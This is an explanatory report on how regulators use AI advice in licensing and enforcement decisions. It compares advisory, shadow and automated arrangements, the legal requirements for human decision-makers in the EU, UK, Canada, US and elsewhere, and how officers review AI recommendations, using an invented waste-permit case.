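# Human Review of AI Advice in Licensing and Enforcement Decisions, and Advisory Pilots Before Automation

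## Where AI advice enters a licensing or enforcement decision

Regulators are public bodies that give permission for restricted activities, such as running a bank or a landfill, and penalise people and firms that break the rules. A determination is a regulator's binding decision on one party, such as granting a licence. An adverse decision is a determination that goes against the party, such as a refusal, suspension, debt or fine.

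Officers who make determinations increasingly work with software that sorts cases, predicts risks or drafts letters. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024) describes a 2020 report that found 157 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) across 64 US federal agencies, and a later Government Accountability Office count of more than 1,200 current and planned uses. Both counts cover far more than licensing and enforcement. How much a person still decides in any single case depends on the step at which the software's output enters and on what happens to that output if nobody acts on it.

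### Predictive and generative AI

The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), a guide for New Zealand's regulators, describes the two kinds of AI that matter most in this work. Predictive AI learns patterns from past data to classify, score or forecast, as when a system uses historical compliance data to flag high-risk licence applications. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new content, including document summaries, draft letters and answers to questions.

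Predictive and generative systems go wrong in different ways. If past officers treated similar applicants unfairly, a predictive system that learns from their decisions tends to repeat the pattern. A generative system can produce a fluent statement with no basis in fact, called a hallucination. An officer can check a generated summary by reading the original document. A risk score is harder to check, because a score of 80 out of 100 for one applicant is neither true nor false. To check it, someone has to look at many applicants with that score and count how many later broke the rules.

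A regulator can also automate decisions without either kind. For example, a program that fines every driver above a set speed applies a fixed rule and does not learn from data, but it raises the same question of who checks the result.

### The steps of a determination

Here are two invented cases before an environmental regulator. Tern Recycling applies for a permit to run a yard where lorries unload waste for sorting. Dunmore Skips already has such a permit, which limits it to 500 tonnes on site, but it may be storing more.

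| Step | Tern's application | Dunmore's enforcement case | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Tern sends a form, a site plan and a fire plan | A neighbour complains, or software flags an odd tonnage return | Sort cases by type, urgency or risk |
| Completeness check | An officer looks for missing documents | An officer looks for gaps in the evidence | Flag a missing or expired document |
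| Assessment | The officer compares the plans with the legal test | An inspector measures the waste; the officer compares the result with the permit | Search rules, summarise documents, score risk |
| Recommendation | Grant, with a height limit on the stacks | Fine of £8,000 | Recommend an outcome |
| Decision | Grant or refusal | Fine, warning or no action | Decide, if the regulator lets the output take effect |
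| Reasons | A letter explains the conditions or the refusal | A notice sets out the breach and the amount | Draft the letter or notice |
| Appeal | Tern contests a refusal or a condition | Dunmore contests the breach or the amount | Sort appeals, summarise the file |

Tern's case starts with Tern's own request, while Dunmore's starts when a person or a program picks Dunmore out. Karanicolas, who wrote for a US federal body that studies agency procedure, counts detection and investigation as parts of enforcement, along with prosecution. His main examples of AI involve detection. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automated targeting of facility inspections.

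The completeness check can have the same effect as a refusal, even though it looks clerical. If software fails to recognise a scanned certificate and returns Tern's application as incomplete, the yard stays shut, and Tern may have no refusal to appeal against.

Officers use most of their judgement in assessment, and this is also where AI has its most varied uses. A search tool can find the rule on fire breaks in a manual of several hundred pages, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation already gives its permit advisers such a tool. A predictive model can score Tern against earlier operators. In Dunmore's case, software can compare the weighbridge records with the declared tonnage and flag any mismatch for an inspector to explain.

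The written reasons come near the end of the process but need care, because Tern will use the letter to work out whether the regulator made a mistake. A generative system can write a persuasive letter from the file and the outcome alone, and that letter may omit what actually influenced the officer, such as a high risk score. Tern then can't contest it. Appeals have a similar problem, because a reviewing officer who starts from the same AI summary as the first officer starts with the same omissions.

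The Ministry for Regulation considers AI most appropriate for preparatory tasks: sorting applications by risk indicators, checking completeness, validating data against known rules and flagging inconsistencies. It reserves statutory decisions on licences and enforcement for authorised people. Many laws make a similar distinction, with important practical differences.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the AI's output on Tern's application is "refuse". Tern plans to stack waste four metres from the boundary, and the usual minimum is six. The output is wrong because page 14 of the fire plan shows a fire wall that makes four metres acceptable. The result depends on which of four arrangements the regulator has chosen.

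In **shadow mode**, the AI produces outputs on real cases, but the officers deciding those cases do not see them. The officer reads the fire plan, finds the fire wall and grants the permit. Her colleagues later compare her decision with the stored output and learn that the system misses fire walls. The error does not harm Tern, but the regulator saves no time and learns little about how the officer would have acted if she had seen the advice to refuse.

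In **advisory mode** the officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision. She reads that the stacks stand too close to the boundary and must choose how far to check. The site plan does show four metres, so she refuses the permit if she stops there, but grants it if she reads on to page 14. This is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the AI's output takes effect. How well this protects Tern depends on how carefully she reads, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes careful reading less likely.

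Under **automated determination with later review**, the system itself sends the refusal, which binds Tern at once. An officer reviews the case afterwards, say within ten days. She finds the wall and withdraws the refusal, but Tern may have lost a contract by then. Many regulators would lack the resources to re-examine every case and would review a sample instead, so Tern's remedy would depend on whether its case was selected.

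Under **automated determination reviewed only on complaint**, no officer opens the file unless Tern objects. Tern has to understand the letter, see that the system overlooked the wall, and object before the deadline. If Tern gives up, the regulator's records show an uncontested refusal that looks the same as a correct one. A wrongly granted permit is even less likely to be discovered, since the applicant has no reason to complain and the neighbours may not know they can.

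Three terms describe how people correct such errors. An override occurs when an officer rejects an AI recommendation before the regulator issues a decision. A challenge occurs when an affected party contests an issued decision. A reversal occurs when a contested decision is changed on internal review or appeal. Overrides occur only in advisory mode, because officers have no recommendation to reject in shadow mode and do not review the output of an automated determination before it affects the party.

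A regulator can combine arrangements. It could let software grant simple applications and send every proposed refusal to an officer, or automate the completeness check and keep the assessment in advisory mode. An arrangement can also be advisory in name only. The Ministry for Regulation warns that decisions can drift toward automation without anyone consciously choosing it, and Karanicolas finds putting a human in the loop unsatisfactory because human review is not always meaningful. Tern would probably fare no better with an officer who has two minutes per file than with a system that sent the refusal directly.

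The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a comparable scale for financial firms in its July 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* lists the scale's five levels of autonomy. At the "Approver" level, AI prepares the work and a person signs off on key steps, which resembles advisory mode. At the "Observer" level, AI executes approved actions while a person monitors, which is close to automated determination with later review. The scale has no separate level for shadow mode or for review only on complaint. This matters less for a bank, whose dissatisfied customers can often go elsewhere, than for a permit office with no competitor.

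### Choosing whom to inspect

The law tends to give regulators wide discretion over which firms to inspect, and to give firms no appeal, because selection usually makes no finding against a firm and takes away no right. A sanction requires evidence of a breach and a chance for the firm to respond. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, the FCA must send a firm a warning notice before fining it, allow time for a response, and then issue a decision notice that the firm can take to a tribunal. None of these steps applies when a supervisor selects a firm for inspection. A court might still intervene over a discriminatory choice, but the firm would first have to find out how the regulator chose.

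Selection for inspection still affects who is sanctioned. Suppose Dunmore's regulator oversees 1,000 yards, half in cities and half in the countryside, and one in ten breaks its permit in both places. The regulator can make 100 visits a year. Its risk model was trained on old complaints, which city neighbours make more often, so it assigns 80 visits to cities. If the model cannot distinguish yards that comply from those that don't within each group, inspectors will find about eight breaches in cities and two in the countryside. All ten fines may be correct and survive any appeal, yet a city operator who breaks the rules is four times as likely to be fined as a rural one. If the regulator then trains its next model on the list of fines, cities will look four times as risky as the countryside.

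That does not make risk-based selection improper. A regulator that can visit only one yard in ten has to choose, and using a model that picks out bad operators will catch more of them than choosing at random. A few random visits each year would help show whether the model does pick them out. The example still casts some doubt on the Ministry for Regulation's decision to class risk-based triage as a lower-risk use. That classification is reasonable for licence applications, since an applicant low in the queue should still get an answer, but in enforcement a yard ranked low may never be inspected.

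A firm may also change its conduct after being picked, before any finding. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, sends advisory letters to alert companies that they may be at risk of enforcement. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) calls them an effective way to get better outcomes for consumers without the resources of a full case. According to Freshfields' *The CMA’s 2026-2027 Annual Plan*, the authority reported that many businesses had changed their behaviour after it issued 100 letters on pressure selling and drip pricing, the practice of adding fees late in a purchase. Because the CMA had made no determination, those businesses had no decision to appeal.

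### The plans of the FCA and the CMA in 2026

Both authorities announced larger roles for AI in 2026, mostly in finding and sorting cases. The plans that come closest to making a determination concern authorisation, the FCA's term for licensing a firm. In its 2026/27 programme, the FCA said it was developing an AI tool to speed up authorisations and testing others to identify key risks earlier, with its people "remaining at the heart of decision-making". As described, the authorisation tool would be advisory. The FCA also planned to have generative AI review documents that firms submit, and to begin using it across authorisations and supervision, the continuing oversight of licensed firms. It described the testing as successful but published no figures with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests compared the software's reading of a document with an experienced officer's.

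The same flag can inform both licensing and enforcement decisions. In its programme for the previous year, the FCA included network analytics, software that maps links between firms and people, to identify harmful networks and give context to its authorisation and supervision teams. The FCA also promised faster action on higher-risk cases, including enforcement. A link to a suspect network could therefore count against a new applicant and also prompt an investigation of an existing firm.

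The more ambitious plans involve agentic AI, which differs from generative AI in that it can plan and carry out tasks toward a set goal (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In June, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the authority was exploring such a system as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. It would process a billion rows of data a day alongside supervisors' judgement. By October, in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, was describing the FCA as a future "agentic regulator". The National Law Review (2026) reports that the first responder will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, which should free supervisors for more complex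 work.

AI advice appeals to regulators largely because they have so many firms to supervise. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, and in 2028 it will take on anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal and accounting firms. Supervisors could not examine all of them closely, so software that ranks the firms will largely determine which ones they examine.

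Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* adds that the FCA wants to intervene more quickly when it identifies potential problems. The type of intervention matters because an automated question about an odd trade report is an inquiry the firm can answer, while an automated restriction on the firm's business would be a determination. The FCA has not announced any automated restrictions of this kind.

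The CMA's Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool scans public tender data for suspicious patterns that may point to a cartel, and the authority is developing agentic AI to detect consumer harms at scale. The CMA maintains that such technology "complements, rather than replaces" its legal and economic analysis, according to the National Law Review. The CMA's Internet Lab simulates a consumer's path through a website and captures evidence to support enforcement. A pattern in tender data only gives investigators a lead, whereas a captured web page can go into the file on which the CMA bases a fine. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to impose fines for breaches of consumer law without first going to court.

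## Laws that require a human decision-maker

If Tern's officer signs the software's recommended refusal without opening the fire plan, a person has acted before the output took effect, but laws differ on whether that is enough. Under EU and UK data protection law, the answer depends on whether she took a real part in the decision. Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision only when the likely harm passes a set level. The EU's AI Act and US budget office policy mostly concern how an agency designs and staffs its oversight. Under general administrative law, which is older than any of these, the answer depends on who holds the power to refuse Tern and what reasons that person gave.

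### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them to a similar degree. A licence refusal or a fine easily meets the condition on effects, so for regulators most disputes will be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

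When all three conditions hold, the decision is banned unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or an EU or national law authorises it and sets its own suitable safeguards. A regulator will nearly always need an authorising law, because a permit is not a contract and someone who cannot work without one cannot freely refuse consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

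The GDPR protects living people, so it covers decisions about a taxi driver's licence or a sole trader's permit, but not a limited company's permit. Much of the work of regulators such as Tern's therefore falls outside Article 22. Police and prosecutors handling criminal cases follow a separate EU directive with a similar ban.

A person who suspects a breach can complain to the national data protection authority, sue, or claim compensation. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.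 But each member state decides whether its authority can fine public bodies, so a permit office may face no fine.

### When a score is itself the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered how early in a process a decision can occur. A German lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave a general outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

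The Court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

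The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to permits is an inference, but Article 22 covers legal effects of any kind. Suppose a vendor sells risk scores to a licensing authority whose officers refuse nearly every driver who scores below 40. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor has probably made an automated decision even though an officer signs each refusal. The Court did not say what percentage of scores officers must follow before they count as relying "strongly" on them. If officers rejected a large share of recommendations (a high override rate), that would help the authority show that they think for themselves. A low override rate is weaker evidence that they don't, because officers who think for themselves would also agree with a score that was usually right.

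When one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision, the question is how much its staff contribute. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the review was much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had shown so little of what the reviewers did.

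Article 22 has not changed, but the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. One change would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22.

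The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers research, cookies and the definition of personal data but does not mention Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after it agrees its own position. The contract change would in any case matter more to banks than to regulators, because regulators would still need an authorising law.

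### The UK's right to a human afterwards

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

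The rules still apply when a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts licence refusals, permits, penalties and fines among decisions with a legal effect. An organisation may automate such a decision if it tells the person about it, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the outcome. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation also needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or a legal authority. It also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes pre-approved by Parliament.

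A UK regulator can therefore send an automated refusal first and involve a person later if the applicant asks. This makes the definition of "meaningful" matter less than in the EU, but it still determines whether the applicant gets the four safeguards. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out what the person involved should do or have. The right-hand column below applies each criterion to Tern's officer.

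| The ICO's draft criterion | How Tern's officer could fall short |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | She sees the file after the refusal letter has gone |
| Can influence the outcome | Her comments go into a log that nobody reads before the letter goes out |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Only her manager can grant a permit against the software's advice |
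| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Nobody has told her that the system misses fire walls |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | She reads the site plan but not the fire plan |

The officer should meet these criteria in every case. The ICO therefore rejects occasional spot checks, because if a regulator reviews one refusal in ten, the other nine have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The ICO expects a record of what the person did, and asks organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, because reviewers find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. It gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags a late employee and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

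A regulator could also fall outside the rules if its software does too little to count as making a decision. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as a list of accepted payment cards, makes no decision of its own. A program that returns every application with an expired certificate would probably fit that description. If a machine-learning model instead misreads Tern's scanned certificate as expired, the practical effect on Tern is the same, but the case for treating the returned form as a decision is much stronger because the model has evaluated something.

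Organisations may also misjudge whether their tools support decisions or make them. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that human involvement was often not meaningful. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The first finding concerns recruitment, but a licensing team with a long queue has the same reasons to trust a ranked list.

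None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and its *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September, as the ICO (2026) had announced. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* does not expect that code to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

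The UK has a separate version of its rules for criminal enforcement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, uses the same test of meaningful involvement but covers only decisions with an adverse effect. An authority can withhold the safeguards if, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. These rules could affect Dunmore's owner if the regulator prosecutes instead of imposing a civil fine.

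### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on the likely harm of a decision. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, has had it in place since 2019. It applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by calling a tool advisory. It covers only federal administrative decisions and excludes national security systems and systems in a test environment.

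Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact | Who may decide | Outside expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system | None | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system | At least one | None |
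| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision | At least two | Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also define the points where people step in before the final decision. At every level, it must explain decisions meaningfully and tell the affected party how to challenge them.

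The boundary between Levels II and III therefore determines whether a human must make the final decision, and a system's level depends on its questionnaire score. The questionnaire gives points for impact and separate points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and data checks. A system with 51% to 75% of the possible impact points is at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction, it can take 15% off the impact score. With that deduction, a licensing system that scores 55% for impact would drop to Level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify that change for applicants as a group, but they do less for an individual applicant whose fire wall the software missed.

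Karanicolas argues that risk-based rules like the Canadian directive handle structural harms better than harms to individuals, and predictable, measurable harms better than unforeseen ones. He still considers the directive a useful model for the US, but warns that risk assessments depend heavily on the spirit in which agencies carry them out. Because the directive is an internal government policy, a department that ignores it answers mainly to the Treasury Board, although an applicant can still ask a court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law.

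### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing systems it classes as high-risk between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the user, which could be a regulator, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The user must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell individuals when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them.

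Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, an automated decision can comply with the AI Act if trained staff can monitor the system and intervene, but the GDPR may still forbid it.

Whether a regulator's system is high-risk depends mostly on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list covers several uses close to licensing and enforcement:

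- deciding who receives, keeps or must repay essential public benefits and services
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- assessing evidence, or profiling people, in criminal investigations
- deciding on access to education and managing workers

The list omits business licences, professional registration, building permits, environmental permits and administrative fines. It also omits the choice of which firms to inspect, unless that choice is part of a criminal investigation. According to the Act's preamble, systems used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. A regulator could dispute whether a particular licence gives access to an "essential" service, but Tern's permit and Dunmore's £8,000 fine both appear to fall outside the list.

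Karanicolas observes that AI accountability rules, in the US and elsewhere, rarely treat regulatory enforcement as a separate category. Annex III of the EU AI Act does not either. Even a use listed there is exempt from the high-risk duties if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Some checks that an application is complete might qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

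The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses in Annex III, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even before the delay, the 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

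Once the duties apply, a person adversely affected by a decision based on a listed system can ask the regulator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises AI. The Act gives no general right to have a human decide the case again.

### The US memorandum and its treatment of pilots

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to critical government services. The definition applies whether or not a human oversees the AI, and it covers effects on "an individual or entity", so the rules can protect companies too.

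An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it, arrange suitable human oversight, and consult users and the public. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and requires them to stop using a system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

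The memorandum lets an agency run a pilot without meeting all the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, its scale and duration are limited, and people can opt in or out with proper notice where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum does not distinguish between pilots in shadow mode and those in advisory mode. The exception makes sense in shadow mode, where the pilot cannot affect the applicant. It is more worrying in advisory mode, because an applicant can lose a permit even during a short trial.

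M-25-21 requires agencies, "when appropriate", to give individuals timely human review of AI-enabled decisions and a chance to appeal negative effects. Agencies can use an existing appeal process and should not put unnecessary burdens on the person. The previous memorandum, M-24-10, also required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21 dropped that as a separate minimum practice. An applicant who does not know that software recommended a refusal may have no reason to ask whether anybody checked the recommendation.

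Karanicolas wrote his report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body on agency procedure, while M-24-10 was still in force. He thought the memorandum would significantly improve transparency but feared that this might weaken accountability. An agency can publish a long list of its AI systems without giving anyone a way to change how it uses them. He also objected that terms such as "fair", "safe" and "explainable" had no proper operational definition. His proposals include publishing risk assessments, giving affected groups real influence over policy, and planning how to retire systems that fail. M-25-21 partly addresses the last proposal by requiring agencies to stop non-compliant uses, but it lets each agency decide what oversight is suitable.

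In December 2024, the Conference adopted a recommendation, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, which advises agencies but does not bind them. An applicant ordinarily cannot enforce an OMB memorandum in court, so an agency's failure to train its reviewers would matter mainly to OMB, Congress and the agency's inspector general.

### Who holds the power to decide

A statute usually gives a minister, a board or an authorised officer the power to grant or refuse a licence. If nobody with that power made the decision, a refusal may have no legal effect, however accurate the software was.

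A rule requiring human judgement can work against the people it is meant to protect, as the Australian case of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer generated a letter that appeared to offer Mr Pintarich a reduced debt if he paid by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that no officer had gone through that process. The dissenting judge thought the law should recognise that technology has changed how officials make decisions. On the majority's approach, a person who receives a favourable automated letter may be unable to rely on it.

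Legislatures can avoid the problem by authorising computers to make decisions. Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the results as the minister's own. If the program malfunctions, the minister can substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant. Australia's medicines regulator has a comparable power under the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. These provisions establish who made a decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debts based on averaged income, was unlawful because averaging could not prove the debts.

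Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A fixed fee for renewing a licence could qualify, but a judgement about whether an applicant is trustworthy might not, depending on how much latitude the statute leaves the authority.

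A companion rule in section 24 requires an authority that uses automation to consider facts the party submits that the automatic process would miss, such as Tern's fire wall. Section 35a is also compatible with the GDPR, because the provision that allows automation can serve as the authorising law that Article 22 requires, as long as it contains safeguards. A party can challenge an automated act by the same routes as one issued by an official.

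### Reasons for the decision

A duty to give reasons applies whether or not anyone used AI. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant and briefly state the grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. Before suspending or revoking a licence, the agency must give the licensee written notice and a chance to comply, unless the misconduct was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

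A court can set aside an arbitrary decision, including one where the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. It judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so agency lawyers cannot invent better ones afterwards. If the agency's letter gave only "high risk score" as the reason, Tern would have a good argument that the decision was arbitrary. A fluent letter drafted by a generative system is harder to challenge, even though the officer who signed it may have had no reasons of her own.

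In 1936 the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official who decides must consider the evidence. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not ordinarily probe how an official reached a conclusion. Because US courts are reluctant to do this, an applicant who suspects that an officer approved a recommendation without reading it will struggle to prove it. The ICO has proposed that organisations record human involvement in each case, which would produce the kind of evidence such an applicant needs.

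In New Zealand, section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask how a public body reached a decision that affects them. In its May 2026 guidance, the Ministry for Regulation draws on this right and tells regulators to document the role AI played so that they can explain it. The guidance is not legally binding, and breaching it would not by itself invalidate a licence refusal.

It is still more specific than most of the laws above about what a reviewer should be able to do. The authorised officer should understand the system well enough to question it, recognise when its output does not fit the case, and defend the decision without relying on what the AI suggested. Tern's officer has not met the last requirement if she cannot explain the refusal without pointing to the software.

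To guard against automation bias, the Ministry also tells regulators to examine both how reviewers behave and how the system performs. Its checklist covers whether the points for human review, override and appeal are clear, and whether someone could reconstruct from the records how a decision was made. For higher-risk uses, the Ministry advises against buying a system whose vendor cannot explain its outputs in terms that decision-makers understand. This advice assumes that a well-prepared officer can catch the system's mistakes, but the scholar Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, doubts that people can do so reliably.

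### One refusal under four sets of rules

If Tern is a sole trader, data protection law applies to its application. The officer has the authority to disagree with the software's advice to refuse. She spends two minutes on the file, confirms the four-metre gap on the site plan and signs the refusal without reaching page 14 of the fire plan.

**In the EU**, the regulator would argue that Article 22 does not apply, because an officer with real authority checked the central fact. This argument might succeed, since no EU rule sets a minimum reading time and a decision made carelessly by a human still counts as a human decision. It would be much weaker if the regulator's records showed that the officer signed every refusal within seconds. If it failed, the regulator would need a law authorising automated refusals, and in Germany such a law could not cover a permit that involved discretion. Without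 such a law, the refusal would breach the GDPR. The AI Act's oversight duties would not help Tern even after December 2027, because Annex III omits environmental permits.

**In the UK**, the ICO's draft criteria count against the regulator because the officer did not take the fire plan into account. But the consequence of failing the test is milder, since the regulator could still lawfully issue the refusal as an automated decision if it told Tern about the decision and provided the other three safeguards. Tern could then point to page 14 and ask for a person to look again. If the regulator wrongly believed its officer's two minutes were enough, it would probably not have offered those safeguards, and Tern might have to find the ordinary permit appeal on its own.

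**In Canada**, provinces issue most permits of this kind, so this example assumes a federal one. The directive would apply because the software assisted the officer. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, and the officer formally did. The department could have refused the permit without her at Level II. At either level, it would owe Tern a meaningful explanation of the refusal and information about how to challenge it. If the explanation mentioned the four-metre gap, Tern could see at once what the officer had missed.

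**In the US**, again assuming a federal permit, the agency would first have to decide whether the software was high-impact. The recommendation was clearly a principal basis for the refusal, but it is arguable whether a waste permit counts as access to a critical government service or falls under another high-impact heading. If the software is high-impact, the agency must test it and offer human review, even though an officer signed the refusal. Even if it is not, Tern can challenge the refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the agency to state its grounds. A court may well send the decision back if those grounds ignore a fire wall described in Tern's application.

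If Tern were a limited company, the EU and UK rules on automated decisions would not apply to its permit. The Canadian directive would still apply, because it covers businesses that deal with federal departments, and so would the American duty to give reasons. In Europe, the company would have to rely on the permit statute and general administrative law. It could still win its case based on page 14, but it would have no data protection right to find out that software had recommended the refusal.

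## How officers review AI advice and how often they catch its errors

Tern's officer missed the fire wall, even though her review may have been enough to satisfy EU data protection law. A review can pass a legal test and still catch few mistakes. The number it catches depends on working conditions, such as the order in which documents appear on the officer's screen and the length of her queue. Whether the review makes decisions more accurate also depends on how often the software is wrong.

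### One review from start to finish

Suppose an officer's screen first shows the AI's recommendation to refuse an application because the stacks are too close to the boundary. She checks that claim against the site plan, which confirms it in under a minute. If the screen had shown her the plans first and withheld the recommendation until she entered her own view, she would not have known to look for the four-metre gap, so she would have had more reason to keep reading.

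Her mistake is a typical case of automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as she did. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system raised no alert. She would have made an error of omission if Tern's insurance had expired and she had granted the permit without checking because the software hadn't flagged it. An officer who opens only the documents that the software cites risks both errors.

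She also needs the original documents. If the regulator archives the fire plan separately and gives her only an AI summary, she cannot find the wall, however careful she is, unless the summary includes it.

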